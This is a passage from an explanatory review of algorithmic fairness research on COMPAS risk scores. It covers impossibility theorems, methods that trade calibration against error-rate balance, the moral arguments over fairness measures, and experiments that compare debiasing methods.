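Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked what a designer can still achieve if calibration has to stay. They measure errors with the averages from the proof above. The generalized false positive rate is x, the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is 1 − y. For a calibrated score:

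1 − y = [(1 − p) / p] × x

All the calibrated scores for a group therefore lie on a straight line through the origin of a graph with one error rate on each axis. The slope of the line depends on the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates have different lines, which cross only at the origin, where both error rates are zero. This proves the theorem geometrically. A designer can still equalize one of the two rates, because a vertical or horizontal line can cross both groups' lines, but the other rate will then differ. If both groups have a generalized false positive rate of 35 per cent, their generalized false negative rates at the Broward base rates are 33 and 54 per cent.

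If the less accurately scored group's predictions cannot be improved, the only way to match the groups is to make the other group's predictions worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in that other group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the base rate is right on average for a random sample. They prove that no other method can keep the scores calibrated and match the groups with fewer errors. They still find the result unsatisfactory because it makes some people's assessments depend on chance and does not help the group with worse predictions.

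Even this failed on COMPAS scores. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in a group that group's base rate, so the average score of white defendants with no new arrest cannot exceed the white base rate. The average for black defendants with no new arrest was higher than the white base rate. Pleiss and colleagues could equalize both error rates only by giving up calibration. They concluded that it would be most useful to improve predictions for the group with more errors, by collecting more data or finding better inputs.

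### Calibrated scores with balanced decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to have both calibration and equal error rates by applying them to different outputs. The score must be calibrated within groups, while the yes-or-no decisions made by applying a common cut-off to the score must have equal error rates across groups.

Suppose that a designer can achieve an FPR of 30 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both groups. With the Broward base rates, 68 per cent of people labelled high-risk in the first group would have a new arrest, compared with 57 per cent in the second. Among people labelled low-risk, the figures would be 38 and 27 per cent. The designer can give each person the percentage for their group and label as a score. These scores are calibrated, because each is the true rate for the people who receive it. A cut-off of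 50 per cent for both groups reproduces the original labels, so the error rates remain equal.

This does not contradict the theorem. People with no new arrest still have an average score of 47 per cent in one group and 36 per cent in the other, so the scores are not balanced even though the decisions are.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that the approach works only if, in both groups, the arrest rate among people labelled high risk is at least as high as the cut-off and the rate among those labelled low risk is below it. In the example, a cut-off of 60 per cent would fail because nobody in the second group would count as high risk. More accurate predictions widen the range of cut-offs that work. Reich and Vijaykumar also developed an algorithm that searches for the most accurate score meeting both requirements. They report that it removed the error gaps in COMPAS while keeping calibration. Pleiss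 and colleagues could not do this because they tried to balance average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar balance only the decisions.

The drawback is that predictive parity fails. In the example, a high-risk label is correct for 68 per cent of the people who receive it in one group and 57 per cent in the other. The decisions also generally differ from those that would minimise errors. Although the cut-off is the same for everyone, the score it is applied to can depend on group membership. A court that objects to separate cut-offs by race might well object to this too.

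### Equally reliable labels

The opposite choice is to make labels equally reliable and accept unequal error rates. Calibrated scores alone do not guarantee equally reliable labels. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives the best possible decisions when high-risk labels must be right equally often in both groups and low-risk labels must be wrong equally often. The method needs only each person's group and a calibrated score with a finite number of values.

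The solution usually applies a different rule to each group, and the rule for at least one group is partly random. On FICO credit scores, the ordinary rule was 88.2 per cent accurate overall, but its positive predictions were right 91 per cent of the time for white borrowers and 79 per cent of the time for black borrowers. Under the adjusted rule, positive predictions were right 91 per cent of the time for both groups, and overall accuracy fell to 86.8 per cent.

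For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett treated the scores as calibrated by assigning each score the combined rearrest rate of black and white defendants. The most accurate rule then labels black defendants high risk from a score of 5. For white defendants the rule is partly random, and the closest simple threshold is 6. Compared with a threshold of 5 for everyone, this rule labels fewer white defendants high risk, which makes those labels more reliable but also lowers white defendants' false positive rate. Fully meeting Northpointe's standard in this way would have widened the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica objected to.

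The paper also shows how to find, among the rules with equally reliable labels, the one closest to equal error rates. This method becomes harder to apply as the number of groups grows, because a rule that suits all of them may not exist.

### Settling for approximate fairness

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that their three conditions can all hold to within a small margin only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This limits an agency that would accept small gaps on every measure, but the theorem does not establish how small the gaps could be in a case like Broward.

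Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound for demographic parity and error-rate balance. The gap between the groups in the share labelled high risk, plus the larger of the gaps in FPR and FNR, must be at least the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the example with an FPR of 30 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent, the bound is 12 points × 0.30, or 3.6 points. The tool in that example exactly equals the bound, since its error rates are the same for both groups and it labels 45.4 per cent of one group and 41.8 per cent of the other high risk, a gap of 3.6 points.

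So a tool about as informative as COMPAS could come close to meeting both of these measures, which might be surprising given the list of impossible pairs. The larger gap is in predictive parity, at 11 points. How closely a tool can meet a set of fairness measures depends heavily on which measures the set includes.

Matsui Smola and Smola also computed the best achievable trade-off on three datasets, one of them the COMPAS data, using thresholds drawn at random for each group. In every test, requiring equal error rates reduced accuracy only for the group that was easier to predict, much as in the method of Pleiss and colleagues.

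### An accounting identity for unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an exact equation for how far a score departs from these measures:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

Miscalibration here is the difference in outcomes between groups among people with the same score, averaged over scores. Imbalance is the difference in average score between groups among people with the same outcome, averaged over the two outcomes. Both averages give more weight to scores or outcomes that are common and include many people from each group. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

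The equation assumes two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. The proof splits the statistical association between group and outcome in two ways, first by score and then by outcome, and compares the results. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero at every score and outcome, the right-hand side must also be zero, so either the predictions have no error or the groups have equal base rates. This recovers the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

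Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for labels, which can be applied to ProPublica's counts with the cut at 5. Each label is treated as a prediction equal to the rearrest rate of everyone who received it, 62 per cent for high risk and 32 per cent for low risk, which gives a mean squared error of 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3 per cent of the people with a new arrest and 54.7 per cent of those without one, a difference of 0.116. The budget is therefore 0.226 × 0.116, or about 0.026. Gaps in how reliable the labels are account for 44 per cent of it, and gaps in the error rates for the other 56 per cent.

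That split is more even than you would expect from either side's figures, since the error rates differed by about 20 points and the reliability of the labels by only 4 to 6. It is more even because the two labels are only 30 points of risk apart, so a 20-point gap in who gets the high-risk label is a gap of about 6 points in predicted risk. These weights come from the algebra and don't imply that the two kinds of gap matter equally to a defendant.

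The paper tests the equation on the COMPAS data by training new models on the defendants' records and recalibrating them. As the models were given more features, their predictions improved and total unfairness fell in line with the equation, though its division among the measures shifted. The paper then tests debiasing methods from two widely used software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they also increased the total because they made predictions less accurate. Penalising a model for imbalance among people with a new arrest had the same effect. As the penalty grew, this imbalance fell, but miscalibration and total unfairness rose.

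Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together in such predictions, although they are usually described as a trade-off. This holds only for the total of the gaps between groups. A gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other, so a small total can hide large gaps, and a more accurate model can still do worse on the one measure that an agency cares about. But the equation can be used to test any method meant to make a score fairer. If the method leaves accuracy unchanged and the score stays calibrated overall, the method can only have moved unfairness from one measure to another.

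The conflict also depends on the outcome having just two values. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the outcome can be any number between 0 and 1, the groups have different averages, and an imperfect score is still both calibrated and balanced. It might therefore be easier to satisfy both measures when predicting the number of arrests, or the time until one, than when predicting whether an arrest occurs. But Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict returns under some fairly natural conditions.

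### Why a checklist cannot certify fairness

All of these results concern particular measures. The "Pokémon theorem" in Matsui Smola and Smola's paper, named after the game's slogan about catching them all, covers any finite list of fairness criteria. If two groups differ in their data, a model that satisfies every criterion on the list will always violate some other criterion, even when base rates are equal.

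In this argument, the difference between the groups' data is a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion compares the groups' averages on some function of the data, which measures the vector's component in one direction. The criterion is satisfied when that component is zero. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so if the groups differ but satisfy every criterion on the list, the vector must point in a direction the list doesn't cover. A criterion that measures in exactly that direction will show a difference.

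Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as a violation of fairness, which is a very strict standard. The extra criterion might compare the groups on a combination of age and charge that no court would think relevant. According to the paper, a short list is enough if only a limited family of criteria matters, and a well-chosen list leaves less unchecked as it grows. On the COMPAS data, what remained after only two criteria was too small to measure. The result is a good argument against calling a tool "fair" because it has passed an audit, but it has little practical importance for this dataset.

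A second theorem in the paper applies more directly to debiasing. Some methods transform the training data to remove information about group membership, in the hope that any model trained on the result will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, and the transformed data look the same for both groups overall and within each outcome, then those data cannot predict the outcome at all. Such methods can therefore work only if they leave some group information in. In the paper's tests of three of them, most results fell well short of the best trade-off the theory allows.

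### When people respond to the rule

The impossibility theorems treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax, knowing that an imperfect algorithm will then judge them. The cost of complying varies from person to person, and people comply if their cost is no more than the reward for a favourable decision times how much complying raises their chance of one. The base rate therefore depends on the algorithm and the size of the reward.

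A designer can therefore bring about one of the theorem's two exceptions deliberately. The designer first adds randomness to the decisions until both groups have the same error rates, and then sets the reward for each group so that the same share of each group complies. The base rates are then equal too, which ensures predictive parity. Penn and Patty prove that such a scheme always exists in their model, and that it need not discourage anyone from complying.

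But the same decision may have to carry different consequences for different groups. In one example, half of one group and 16 per cent of the other would comply without any reward. The scheme raises the second group to half by rewarding its members for a favourable decision, while members of the first group get nothing for the same decision. If compliance is consistently costlier for one group, unequal rewards are unavoidable. If the costs are more mixed, a single reward can sometimes equalise compliance. In a second example it raises compliance to 84 per cent in both groups, but in a third the only common "reward" that works is a penalty for complying, which lowers both groups to 16 per cent.

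The model is meant for tax compliance, regulation and eligibility for benefits, where people know the rule before they act. It excludes behaviour that has already happened, such as a person's past crimes. The order of events is another reason pretrial risk scores fit the model poorly. In Broward, COMPAS scored defendants before the two years in which ProPublica looked for new arrests, so obeying the law during those years could not have lowered anyone's score.

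## Arguments over which measure shows unfair treatment

The theorems show that an agency usually cannot satisfy every measure of fairness, but they do not show which one it should give up. One group of researchers thinks the choice is easy, because unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair. Their critics answer that this overlooks the people harmed by the errors. Better data could check the factual premises of each argument but could not settle the moral ones.

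### One threshold, unequal error rates

Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of a new arrest, which is either 20 or 60 per cent. It labels everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent as high risk, whatever their group. Each group has 100 people, but the proportion at each risk level differs between groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk (labelled high risk) | 60 | 30 |
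| People at 20% risk (labelled low risk) | 40 | 70 |
| People with a new arrest | 36 + 8 = 44 | 18 + 14 = 32 |
| False positive rate | 24 / 56 = 43% | 12 / 68 = 18% |
| False negative rate | 8 / 44 = 18% | 14 / 32 = 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 36 / 60 = 60% | 18 / 30 = 60% |

The gaps in error rates are slightly larger than in Broward, but any two people with the same risk get the same label. To bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's, the court would have to label only 25 of the 60 riskier people in group A. The other 35 would not get the label that everyone with the same risk in group B receives.

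*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that in law and economics, discrimination is usually judged at the margin, by whether the same standard applies to borderline cases in each group. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

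A group's false positive rate can fall even while its treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offences that mostly involve black people. Suppose that, in the example above, this brings 60 more people from group A into court, each with a 20 per cent risk of a new arrest and a low-risk label. Forty-eight of them will have no new arrest, so the group's false positive rate falls from 43 to 23 per cent (24 / 104), even though the policy has only harmed the group.

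The case for a single threshold rests on comparing the benefit of detention with its harm. Detaining someone with risk r prevents r crimes on average. If preventing a crime has benefit b and detaining a person does harm c, detention is worthwhile when r × b is greater than c, or when r is greater than c / b. A society that considers the benefit of preventing a crime to be twice the harm of a detention should therefore detain people whose risk is above 50 per cent. If b and c are the same for everyone, so is the threshold.

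This argument assumes two facts, that the risk estimates are accurate and that detention does about the same harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the second may be false. If detaining black defendants does more social harm, for instance, a higher threshold for detaining them could be justified. The argument also has a moral premise, that a court may trade a defendant's liberty against crimes that other people might suffer, and that fairness means making the same trade for everyone.

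### The estimated cost in Broward

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much fairness constraints would reduce public safety. They used ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants, and the outcome they predicted was a new arrest for a violent crime within two years. Because COMPAS was not built for Broward, they trained their own model on everything in the data except race. It ranked people slightly better than the COMPAS violence score, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73.

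They then looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30 per cent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. Without any fairness constraint, the best rule is a single risk threshold for all defendants. It would detain 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32 and 14 per cent. They proved that under either demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group. The table gives their estimates for three constraints, compared with the single threshold.

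| Constraint | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The number of detainees is fixed, so each lower-risk person in jail means a higher-risk person goes free. Full error-rate balance would increase violent crime by at least as much as the policy in the second row, because it also requires equal false negative rates. The increases are relative to the violent crime expected under the single threshold, and they cover only the immediate effects of detention. They also assume that arrests for violence are a fair record of violent crime. Some researchers have since argued that the harm from fairness requirements is overstated. Even if the figures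 are right, they don't show that a 7 per cent increase is too much to accept for the sake of fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear which policy is best, though they point out that race-specific thresholds would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the Constitution's equal protection clause.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make the stronger claim that equalizing error rates can hurt both groups. They suppose that the right threshold for detention is a 25 per cent risk of violence. Equal false positive rates in Broward would then require thresholds of 31 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) Some white defendants would go to jail at risks too low to justify it, and black communities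 would suffer more violence, assuming that most violent crime takes place within a community. An expanded version of the paper by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), also titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, concludes that the common definitions typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", which roughly means that some other policy would do better on every goal.

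Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence for the factual premise that most violence stays within communities. But black defendants who avoid jail under the higher threshold are better off. Counting them as part of a group that loses requires adding their interests to those of their neighbours, which is a moral choice.

### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that none of the usual group measures is a requirement of fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. In his thought experiment, each person is randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No method could be expected to do better, and the room plays no part in the prediction.

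The table shows what happens if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 / 20 = 50% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 / 10 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
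| Share predicted heads | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Of the eleven measures Hedden checks, only calibration within groups holds. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even odds and so harder to predict. It would be odd to call this unfair to the people in room B. Unequal base rates cannot explain the difference either, since both rooms have a base rate of 50 per cent.

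Hedden admits that people differ from coins. The room someone is in has no effect on their coin, whereas race affects both how people behave and the circumstances that feed into a risk score. But a single fair case that fails a measure proves that fairness does not always require meeting that measure. Hedden also describes a version without coins, in which an algorithm predicts people's behaviour from characteristics they have come by unjustly. People are assigned to rooms at random, so the predictions may reflect an injustice, but they do not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. This version still leaves out what matters most about race, because a randomly assigned room cannot be the reason for the injustice.

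The best-known reply, *People are not coins*, defends the view that "morally distinct types of predictions necessitate different fairness constraints" (Hertweck, 2023, summarizing a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi). One such distinction is that the label on a coin gives that coin's own chance, while a defendant's risk score is an estimate from the records of other people who resemble the defendant in some respects. Unlike anyone in the two rooms, a defendant can object to being judged by what other people did.

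*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* starts from ordinary discrimination in hiring and argues that we should judge algorithms as we judge employers. It concludes, more tentatively, that when base rates differ between groups, it is sometimes right to adjust predictions until the groups' error rates are equal, even if this makes the predictions less well calibrated.

Neither reply refutes Hedden's logical point, but together they show that it settles little about COMPAS. Fairness might require a measure where group membership has shaped the inputs, even though it does not require that measure in the two rooms. Applying this to COMPAS means answering the factual question of whether group membership has shaped its inputs and the moral question of whether that makes unequal errors unfair. Hedden also allows that a failed measure can be evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this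 evidence depends on the population. Defenders of error rates have come to argue something close to this.

### How a calibrated score can hide discrimination

Calibration passes Hedden's test, but it is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant while appearing neutral. Suppose there are 100 black and 100 white defendants. In each group, 50 people have a 10 per cent risk of reoffending, 25 have a 20 per cent risk and 25 have a 40 per cent risk, so the average is 20 per cent. The official scores black defendants accurately, gives every white defendant a score of 20 per cent, and detains anyone above 30 per cent. This sends 25 black defendants and no white defendants to jail. Yet the scores are calibrated, because among people with a score of 20 per cent, a fifth of each group reoffends.

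The official has discriminated by ignoring useful information about the favoured group. A bank that practises redlining, which is illegally refusing loans by neighbourhood, ignores information about the disfavoured group. If it looks only at postcodes, it can turn down a creditworthy applicant from a poor area, and its risk scores will still be calibrated as long as black and white applicants from the same area default equally often.

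An auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether someone withheld information or never had it. In the example of the official, the false positive rates would be 19 per cent for black defendants (15 / 80) and zero for white defendants, which ought to make the auditor suspicious. But error rates can be manipulated in the same way. Corbett-Davies and Goel took a model of violent rearrest in Broward and made it worse for black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all their average score. The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal once the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance, and the people still above the threshold were not the riskiest.

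Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had deliberately left out information, but careless omissions can have the same effect. They recommend inspecting the algorithm itself, which is largely impossible with COMPAS because its weights are secret.

A score can also be calibrated for one set of groups but not for another. COMPAS is close to calibrated by race in Broward, but Corbett-Davies and Goel show that it overstates women's risk. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 were rearrested, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men, and women with a 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a 5. A black woman with a 7 can therefore object that the same score indicates a higher risk for a man, even if the scores are calibrated by race. Checking more groups helps, but everyone belongs to a great many, and only perfect predictions are calibrated within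 all of them.

Including gender in the model would correct the scores for women, but it would also mean treating people differently by group. Hedden illustrates this conflict with coins that have no labels, where everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30 per cent chance. Only scores based on the room would then be calibrated. Hedden would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration. That is a moral judgement, and someone who thinks the state should never assign risk by race could reasonably make the opposite one.

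### What the wrongly detained can object to

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness by separating what a judge should believe from what a judge should do. She gives the example of a mother who finds a bat in her house. The doctor thinks her baby is very unlikely to have rabies but treats the baby anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that a man punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. In both cases the right action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Predictive parity concerns how far a judge can trust a label when the defendant's group is unknown, but it doesn't measure how the harm of mistakes falls on each group.

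*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a false positive is bad for the offender, while a false negative is good for them. Labels that are equally reliable for two groups can therefore leave one group with most of the harmful mistakes.

Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. On ProPublica's counts, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants (44.8 / 28.0) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5 / 47.7). A high ratio may suit an airport search, where missing a terrorist is far worse than searching a harmless traveller. Criminal trials are meant to have a low ratio, following the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman worries that, on the Broward figures, black defendants seem to be held to the airport standard and white defendants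 to the trial standard.

Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead, for the reason Corbett-Davies and Goel give. In groups A and B above, the ratios are 2.4 and 0.4, although the court applied the same threshold to everyone. Hellman therefore treats a gap in the ratio as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness. The records may be wrong, for instance because police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones. Or the records may be right, but the tool may compound an earlier injustice. If people who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts the abuse against them penalizes them for a wrong that someone else did to them.

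The first possibility is factual. The second combines a factual claim about the origins of group differences with a moral duty not to add to an injustice. That duty applies whether or not error rates differ, since the parole board's policy would be just as troubling if every group had the same rates. So the gap in the ratio matters mainly as a sign of other problems.

A more direct complaint does not depend on flawed records or past injustice. A black defendant who stays out of trouble can say that white defendants who also stayed out of trouble were half as likely to get a high-risk label. A defender of the single threshold would answer that nobody could have known who would stay out of trouble, and that a white defendant with the same estimated risk would have received the same label. They disagree about whether to compare people by what they later did or by the evidence available at the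 time, and no dataset can show which comparison is right.

People also disagree about whose interests to count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would ask whether a tool does a minority group more good than harm, counting the effects on members who might become victims of crime. Hellman replies that benefits to others in the group do not settle whether the tool is fair between the people it scores. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), Kasy objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. The argument for a single threshold is open to a similar objection, because it starts from what a policymaker wants to achieve. A policymaker could give more weight to harm to disadvantaged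 people, but the threshold might then not be the same for everyone.

Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, prefer a compromise. They regard calibration and balance in each class of outcome as legitimate concerns of different groups, and they argue that the law usually weighs conflicting interests against each other instead of giving one absolute priority. Their method calculates how the scores would have to change to meet each measure separately, then blends the results using weights that the decision-maker chooses. This is useful to an agency that accepts all of the measures as requirements of fairness. It is of little use to people who agree with Hedden, because they would see any weight on the balance measures as reducing accuracy without making the scores fairer.

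### Predicting from an unequal past

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that the problem comes from prediction itself, not just the choice of measure. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past unless someone intervenes. If black people had more arrests than white people in the past, an accurate forecast will predict more arrests for them in the future. A judge's intuition also relies on the past, but less precisely and less openly, so Mayson expects it to produce as much inequality as an algorithm.

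Mayson therefore doubts the usual remedies. Removing inputs that correlate with race either leaves the disparity in place or makes the predictions worse. Equalizing the outputs imposes a chosen pattern of results on each group, which may match neither the recorded nor the true rates of offending. Abandoning algorithms hides the inequality but does not reduce it.

The right response depends on why past records differ by race. If black and white people commit an offence at the same rate but police arrest black people more, as with marijuana, arrest is a distorted measure of crime. Mayson argues that if nobody can correct the distortion, the state should not use predictions based on those arrests to justify coercion. If the records reflect real differences in serious crime, which Mayson attributes to segregation and lack of opportunity, removing the disparity would make the algorithm less accurate.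 Mayson takes no position on which explanation fits arrests for violence in Broward.

Hardly anyone disputes that prediction relies on past patterns. The argument against abandoning algorithms also depends on the factual premise that judges' own predictions are just as unequal, which needs evidence from courts. The rule against coercion based on distorted records is a demanding moral premise. It would also apply to judges who detain people on their own estimate of risk, since Mayson holds that those estimates rely on the same past patterns.

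Mayson mainly proposes responding to risk with support instead of detention wherever possible. This would change which errors matter. If a high-risk label brought help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive would do little harm, and the people with reason to complain would be those the tool missed, who in Broward were disproportionately white.

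## Experiments that rank debiasing methods

Researchers who build debiasing methods mostly leave that moral argument aside. They take a fairness measure as given and test which method meets it with the smallest loss of accuracy. Large comparisons have rarely produced a stable ranking, partly because of chance and partly because the ranking depends on decisions researchers make before running any method.

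### How a comparison is run

A comparison has seven steps, and a choice at any of them can change the order of the methods.

| Step | What the researcher chooses | How the choice can change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pick data and outcome | Which records, and whether any new arrest counts or only one for violence | A method may do well when base rates are close and badly when they are far apart |
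| Define groups | Black and white people only, white and non-white, or race combined with sex | Some methods accept only two groups, and a tiny group can determine the measured gap |
| Prepare the data | Which columns to keep, how to fill in missing values, how to code categories | The same preparation can help one method and hurt another |
| Split | Which people to train on and which to hold back for testing | Methods with similar results can swap places by chance |
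| Train | The underlying model, and how strongly the method pushes for fairness | A method can win because it started from a better model or left a larger gap |
| Measure | One measure of accuracy and one gap between groups | A method designed for one gap may do badly on another |
| Rank | Average place across datasets, or a plot of accuracy against the gap | An average can hide a method that fails completely on some data |

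On a plot of accuracy against the gap, a method lies on the Pareto frontier if no other method does better on one without doing worse on the other. Ranking two methods on the frontier requires deciding how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

### Two rules with the same accuracy

An imaginary example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A calibrated score gives everyone a risk of 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Group A has 300 people at 20 per cent, 400 at 50 per cent and 300 at 80 per cent, while group B has 500, 300 and 200. In group A, 500 people will be arrested again (60 + 200 + 240), and in group B 410 will (100 + 150 + 160).

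The common rule labels everyone with a risk of 50 per cent or more as high risk. The adjusted rule does the same in group B. In group A, it labels everyone with a risk of 80 per cent as high risk, but only a random 202 (50.5 per cent) of the 400 people with a risk of 50 per cent.

| | Common rule, A | Common rule, B | Adjusted rule, A | Adjusted rule, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 700 | 500 | 502 | 500 |
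| Of these, rearrested | 440 | 310 | 341 | 310 |
| Positive predictive value | 62.9% | 62.0% | 67.9% | 62.0% |
| False positive rate | 260 / 500 = 52% | 190 / 590 = 32% | 161 / 500 = 32% | 190 / 590 = 32% |
| False negative rate | 60 / 500 = 12% | 100 / 410 = 24% | 159 / 500 = 32% | 100 / 410 = 24% |
| Correct labels | 680 | 710 | 680 | 710 |

Each rule labels 1,390 of the 2,000 people correctly, or 69.5 per cent. Their accuracy is the same because either label is right half the time for people with a 50 per cent chance of rearrest. The adjusted rule produces 99 fewer false positives and 99 more false negatives.

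The common rule ranks higher when methods are compared by the gap in positive predictive value, which is about one point under this rule and six under the adjusted rule. The adjusted rule ranks higher on the gap in false positive rates, because it removes a gap of 20 points. It also comes very close to demographic parity, but only the common rule makes low-risk labels equally reliable. This follows from the theorem that no method can be best on every measure when base rates differ.

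The adjusted rule also treats people with a 50 per cent risk differently depending on their group, and none of the columns measures this unequal treatment.

The size of a gap also doesn't show who gained or lost when it closed. The adjusted rule closes the gap in false positive rates by labelling fewer people in group A high risk. Labelling 146 of the lowest-risk people in group B high risk would close it too, but would only add errors. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for such effects on 44 tasks from five datasets, including COMPAS. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group received significantly more favourable predictions in 38 to 84 per cent of tasks, and the advantaged group received significantly fewer in 31 to 63 per cent, counting only large effects. In the COMPAS tasks the favourable prediction is "no recidivism", so a smaller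 gap can mean more high-risk labels for white defendants as well as fewer for everyone else. Applying one method only to the disadvantaged group largely avoided these losses, but this again means treating similar people differently.

### Different splits, different results

Early researchers on debiasing often tested their methods on data they had prepared in their own way, and reported only one or two measures. For *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues built a shared test bed that gave every method the same data and the same splits. They used two ProPublica files, one for any rearrest (6,167 people) and one for violent rearrest (4,010 people). The other datasets were an extract from the 1994 US census, 1,000 German credit records and the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters. They ran four debiasing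 methods and several ordinary models ten times each, training on a random two-thirds of the records and testing on the rest.

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and a single method's results could vary greatly from split to split. In the census data, one method seemed to balance fairness and accuracy best when the aim was to remove discrimination by sex, but its fairness score varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice.

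Some of this variation is sampling error. A third of ProPublica's main file would contain about 600 black and 500 white defendants with no rearrest. In a sample of that size, the gap of 21 percentage points that ProPublica found between false positive rates would have a margin of error of more than 5 points. Two methods tested on the same people share part of that error, so a comparison between them is somewhat more precise, but a difference of one or two points on a single split means little.

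*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty for models trained on 5,855 people in the COMPAS data. Each model had a limit on unfairness, set between 0.01 and 0.5. The models with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 had very different point estimates, but their uncertainty intervals overlapped. Some groups defined by race and sex had only two people.

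Data preparation also affected the results. One of the four methods edits the training data so that each attribute has the same distribution in every group, and any ordinary model can then be trained on the edited data. Recording race as "white" or "not white" instead of in several categories made this method consistently more accurate with a support vector machine, but hardly affected it with other models. Friedler and colleagues suspected that the method works better with larger groups.

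Fairness measures that compare error rates between groups tended to rise and fall together, as did measures that compare the share of each group with a favourable prediction. A ranking by one error rate will therefore often resemble a ranking by another, but may differ a lot from one by demographic parity. Friedler and colleagues recommended reporting at least one measure of each kind, with results for several splits of the data and more than one way of preparing it. Their text gives a correct formula for the true positive rate but wrongly gives "positive predictive value" as another name for it, which confuses the two quantities at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

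### Predictions that change with the training sample

A new split changes both the people a model learns from and the people it has to classify. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, separated the two by keeping the test set fixed and retraining the model many times on resampled training data. They then measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the resulting models agree about a given person. If B models make B₀ low-risk and B₁ high-risk predictions for someone, then:

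self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B × (B − 1)]

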